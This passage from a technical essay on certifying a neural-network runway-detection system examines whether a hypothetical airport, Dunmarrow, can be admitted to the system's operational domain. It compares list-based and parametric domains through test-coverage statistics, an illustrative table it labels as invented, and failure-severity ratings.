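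Ideally, several tested airports share Dunmarrow's full combination of parameter values, with images from every part of the approach. If none does, each pair of those values should at least occur together at some tested airport. An assessor should ask for a list of the combinations of Dunmarrow's values that no tested airport has, and for the tested airport that comes closest to each.

To show that the team tested enough airports, the applicant needs a random sample of all qualifying airports, none of which supplied training data, and a definition of failure fixed before the first flight. The zero-failure bound then gives an upper limit on the share of airports that would fail. Paterson and colleagues instead recommend that people independent of the developers collect test data with an "adversarial mindset", so that difficult cases are over-represented. Such data help find faults but do not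 show how common they are. The applicant should have both random and adversarial test data and report them separately. The assessor should ask who chose the airports, from what list, and what happened to any that the team dropped.

Records that were right at approval may be wrong on the day of a flight. The applicant needs a procedure for checking the latest official data and notices before each flight, and a named person with the authority to withdraw an airport. An airport certificate or last year's photograph can't replace that check. Paterson and colleagues also recommend monitoring the component in service and watching for wider changes that could make the safety requirements outdated. They cite a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design. For Daedalean's landing system, EASA suggests comparing the output with GPS and, where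 available, a radio-based instrument landing system. An assessor should ask how long a crew could keep using the system at Dunmarrow after a change there.

### From similar parameters to similar performance

The hardest step to support is the inference that similar parameter values lead to similar performance. It assumes that small differences in the named parameters have little effect on the model's performance, and that nothing else affects it.

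A team can test the effect of small differences fairly directly. Runways 30 and 34 metres wide belong to the same width class, but from 6 kilometres away they are 4.4 and 5.0 pixels wide in a LARD 2.0 image. The team can generate synthetic runways at widths in between and see whether the failure rate changes suddenly.

It cannot do the same for properties that nobody has listed. If one tested airport has exactly Dunmarrow's parameter values, the data cover that combination completely whether or not the canal makes the model fail at Dunmarrow, so an assessor cannot tell from the coverage figure whether it does.

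Statistical guarantees do not close this gap, because they require inputs from the expected distribution. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls this "an essential prerequisite". Matching parameter values do not establish that an unseen airport's inputs come from that distribution.

The most direct support would be a record of successful predictions. Before flying to a new airport, the team predicts a range for the model's failure rate there, using only the airport's parameter values, and gives the prediction to somebody outside the project. Each range should have a 95 per cent chance of containing the measured rate, so with 40 randomly chosen airports, about two measured rates should fall outside their ranges. If the ranges are right, six or more would fall outside only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so such a result would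 be strong evidence that the parameters leave something out. The ranges also have to be narrow, since a prediction of 0 to 50 per cent would nearly always succeed.

Evidence about how the model works can also help. If the model finds the runway from its edges and markings, and editing the surroundings does not change its answer, that is a reason to expect it to work the same way at the next airport. Valentin and colleagues point out that under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, testing is only one part of verification, because tests cannot show that there are no errors. They propose studying a network's internal activity to help make up for this limit. Neither predictions nor studies of the network can rule out a rare feature that no tested airport had.

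The applicant can also limit the harm if the inference is wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a check that compares the network's output with the runway's known geometry during the approach. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so the equivalent of two coordinates is left for checking. If the network marks the corners of a stretch of canal, the proportions of the marked shape will probably not match Dunmarrow's runway, and the system can withhold guidance.

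The check could miss a stretch with similar proportions, and it would be less sensitive far from the runway, where an error of one pixel matters more. It also needs more measurements than unknowns, and the network Balduzzi and colleagues describe estimates exactly six quantities, so it has no spare ones. They decided against relying only on the four corners, partly because trees or weather can hide them.

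### The decision on Dunmarrow 24

Suppose the applicant has trained the model to ignore canals, confirmed the result at new airports and removed the canal rule from the domain. The applicant has also tested the model at 130 airports, chosen at random from the 1,000 that qualify, and it passed at all of them. Dunmarrow was not in the sample. The findings in the table are invented.

| Sub-claim | Finding | Result |
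|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | The width is exactly 30 m, which eight threshold stripes confirm; the slope is 3.5 degrees; last month's photograph shows all the required markings | Supported |
| Parameters capture what matters | The unexplained variation is small; 38 of 40 predictions were right; five tested airports have canals, and the model did well at all five | Supported, with some doubt |
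| Data cover its values | 14 of its 15 pairs occur; no moorland runway in the data is narrower than 35 m | Not supported |
| Enough airports tested | With 95 per cent confidence, no more than 21 of the 1,000 would fail | Supported |
| Records true on the day | The latest official data and notices show no change | Supported until the next check |

On this evidence, the applicant should not admit Dunmarrow. Nobody has found a fault there, but the combination of a narrow runway and a moor could plausibly cause one. The runway is only about 4 pixels wide from 6 kilometres away, and it contrasts little with the dark peat around it. The model may cope with either condition alone but not with both. The 130 successful tests do not settle this, because none of those airports had both.

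The applicant could test another narrow runway on a moor. This would cover the missing combination for every similar airport, but it would not test Dunmarrow's unlisted features. Tests on synthetic airports could show whether a serious problem is likely, though they are weaker evidence when real runways of this kind exist. Flying approaches to Dunmarrow would test the combination, the canal and everything else in view.

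Suppose 2 per cent of the untested airports have a hidden problem that causes misleading guidance on a quarter of approaches, and that approaches to the others always succeed. At an airport with the problem, the chance that 20 approaches all succeed is 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰). If all 20 succeed at Dunmarrow, the probability that it has the problem falls from 2 per cent to about 1 in 15,000. If the problem affects only one approach in 20, the same 20 successes lower the probability only to 0.7 per cent. Flight checks are therefore good at catching frequent errors, such as regularly mistaking a canal for a runway, but for rarer errors the applicant still depends on evidence from other airports.

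If all 20 approaches succeed, the applicant can add Dunmarrow to the domain by name and still exclude other narrow moorland runways. If the guidance is misleading even once, the applicant should find the cause before relying on the model at any untested airport. The cause may be the untested combination, but it may also be something the parameters omit that could affect other airports too.

### Four forms of the domain

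Admitting Dunmarrow by name would make the domain partly a list. Besides a pure list and a pure parametric domain, an applicant can choose between two mixed forms:

- A parametric domain with an admission check requires a desk review or test flights before the system's first use at an airport.
- A list justified by parameters names every airport, but the team tests only some and argues that the others are similar.

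| Form | Evidence needed | Cost of adding an airport | Response to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure list | Test results from every airport | Tests there and an amendment | The airport stays until somebody removes it |
| Pure parametric domain | All five sub-claims, for the whole domain | Almost nothing | Airports enter and leave as their records change |
| Parametric domain with a check | The same, plus a review or flights at each airport | Perhaps hours for a review, days for flights | An airport leaves when its records change and needs a new check to return |
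| List justified by parameters | Tests at a sample, and a written comparison for the rest | A comparison and an amendment | The airport stays until somebody removes it |

Images from flight tests also take time to label. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that 20 annotators would need about six weeks to label a million images, or roughly 8,300 images per person per week. Twenty approaches at one airport, each lasting 90 seconds and recorded at six frames a second, produce 10,800 images, which is more than a week's work for one person. Labelling only 30 well-spaced frames from each approach reduces the number to 600, which takes less than half a day. For 500 airports, this would cut the labelling from about 650 person-weeks to 36.

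How much work an amendment takes depends on the regulator. EASA notes that it may need new guidance on which changes to an approved design with a learned component are major and which are minor. Extending a list would take much less work if adding an airport counted as a minor change. European rules already provide for airlines to identify and reduce the risks of changes to their operations, so an airline could perhaps do the admission check under those rules.

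A pure list works best for an operator that serves a few dozen airports and rarely adds one, especially if some of them are unusual. A pure parametric domain suits an advisory display for private pilots, who may land at any of thousands of small airfields. An admission check makes sense for an airline with hundreds of fairly ordinary destinations. A desk reviewer could spot the canal in an aerial photograph, but only images from Dunmarrow can show how the model reacts to it. A list justified by parameters is useful when a regulator wants to approve each airport by name but the applicant cannot afford test flights at all of them. That list should mark the untested airports, since readers may otherwise assume that the team has tested them all.

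### How severe a failure each form can justify

Aviation engineers rate failures as Minor, Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic. For Daedalean's advisory display, Balduzzi and colleagues rate a false runway detection as Minor, because the crew can see that the picture does not match the runway. They rate misleading guidance without a warning as Major. In a fully autonomous landing, the same failure would be Catastrophic, because the aircraft could fly into the ground. EASA is more cautious about the display and rates its failures as high as Hazardous. An applicant should agree on the rating with the regulator before choosing between airport parameters and a list of approved airports.

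No rule connects these ratings to a form of domain. The limits below are a judgement based on how much each form leaves untested.

| Form | Most severe failure for which it seems defensible |
|---|---|
| Pure parametric domain | Major, if a pilot can see the runway and ignore the guidance |
| List justified by parameters | Major, or Hazardous if the team has tested nearly every airport |
| Parametric domain with a check | Major with a desk review, Hazardous with test flights |
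| Pure list | Hazardous, or Catastrophic with an independent monitor |

Airport tests alone cannot justify any of the forms where a failure would be Catastrophic. Valentin and colleagues give the target for large passenger aircraft as no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Suppose 299 randomly chosen airports pass. One per cent of all airports could still fail. If the guidance were misleading on 5 per cent of approaches to the failing airports, and landings were spread evenly across all airports, it would be misleading on 5 approaches in every 10,000. If one in a hundred of these ended in an accident and each flight lasted an hour, the accident rate would be 5,000 times the target. Testing every airport would remove much of the uncertainty, but nobody could fly enough approaches to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

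An independent system therefore has to catch the model's errors. Hawkins and colleagues allow an applicant to set less demanding requirements for a learned component when conventional components provide redundancy. They say a person who can take over may also count as redundancy, but warn that people tend to trust machines too readily, which is known as automation bias. For now, the Catastrophic case is mostly theoretical in Europe. Balduzzi and colleagues assign autonomous landing guidance to assurance level A, and EASA's current guidance excludes learned components at that level. They assign the advisory version only to level C.

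### Stated preferences

No applicant, regulator or researcher seems to have published a preference for one of these four forms for runway perception. The closest thing to an applicant's choice is Daedalean's description of the supported runways as "active, marked, hard surface, present in onboard database". This is a parametric domain with a list attached. Each runway's entry in the list consists of its name, coordinates, width and slope, with no test results.

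Balduzzi and colleagues expect that later versions may estimate runway width and slope with onboard sensors and no longer need the database. They also wanted the network to measure standardised runway features, so that the system could "generalize to arbitrary runways". Both points suggest they were aiming for a domain defined only by airport parameters, although they do not compare this with a list of approved airports.

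EASA's objectives allow an operational domain to be stated either as a list of airports or by parameters. Kaakai and colleagues write that a system's operational domain may specify airports, routes and city pairs, which would allow a list. Among companies with systems in service, Waymo comes closest to using a parametric domain with an admission check, because it validates each new area before removing the driver.
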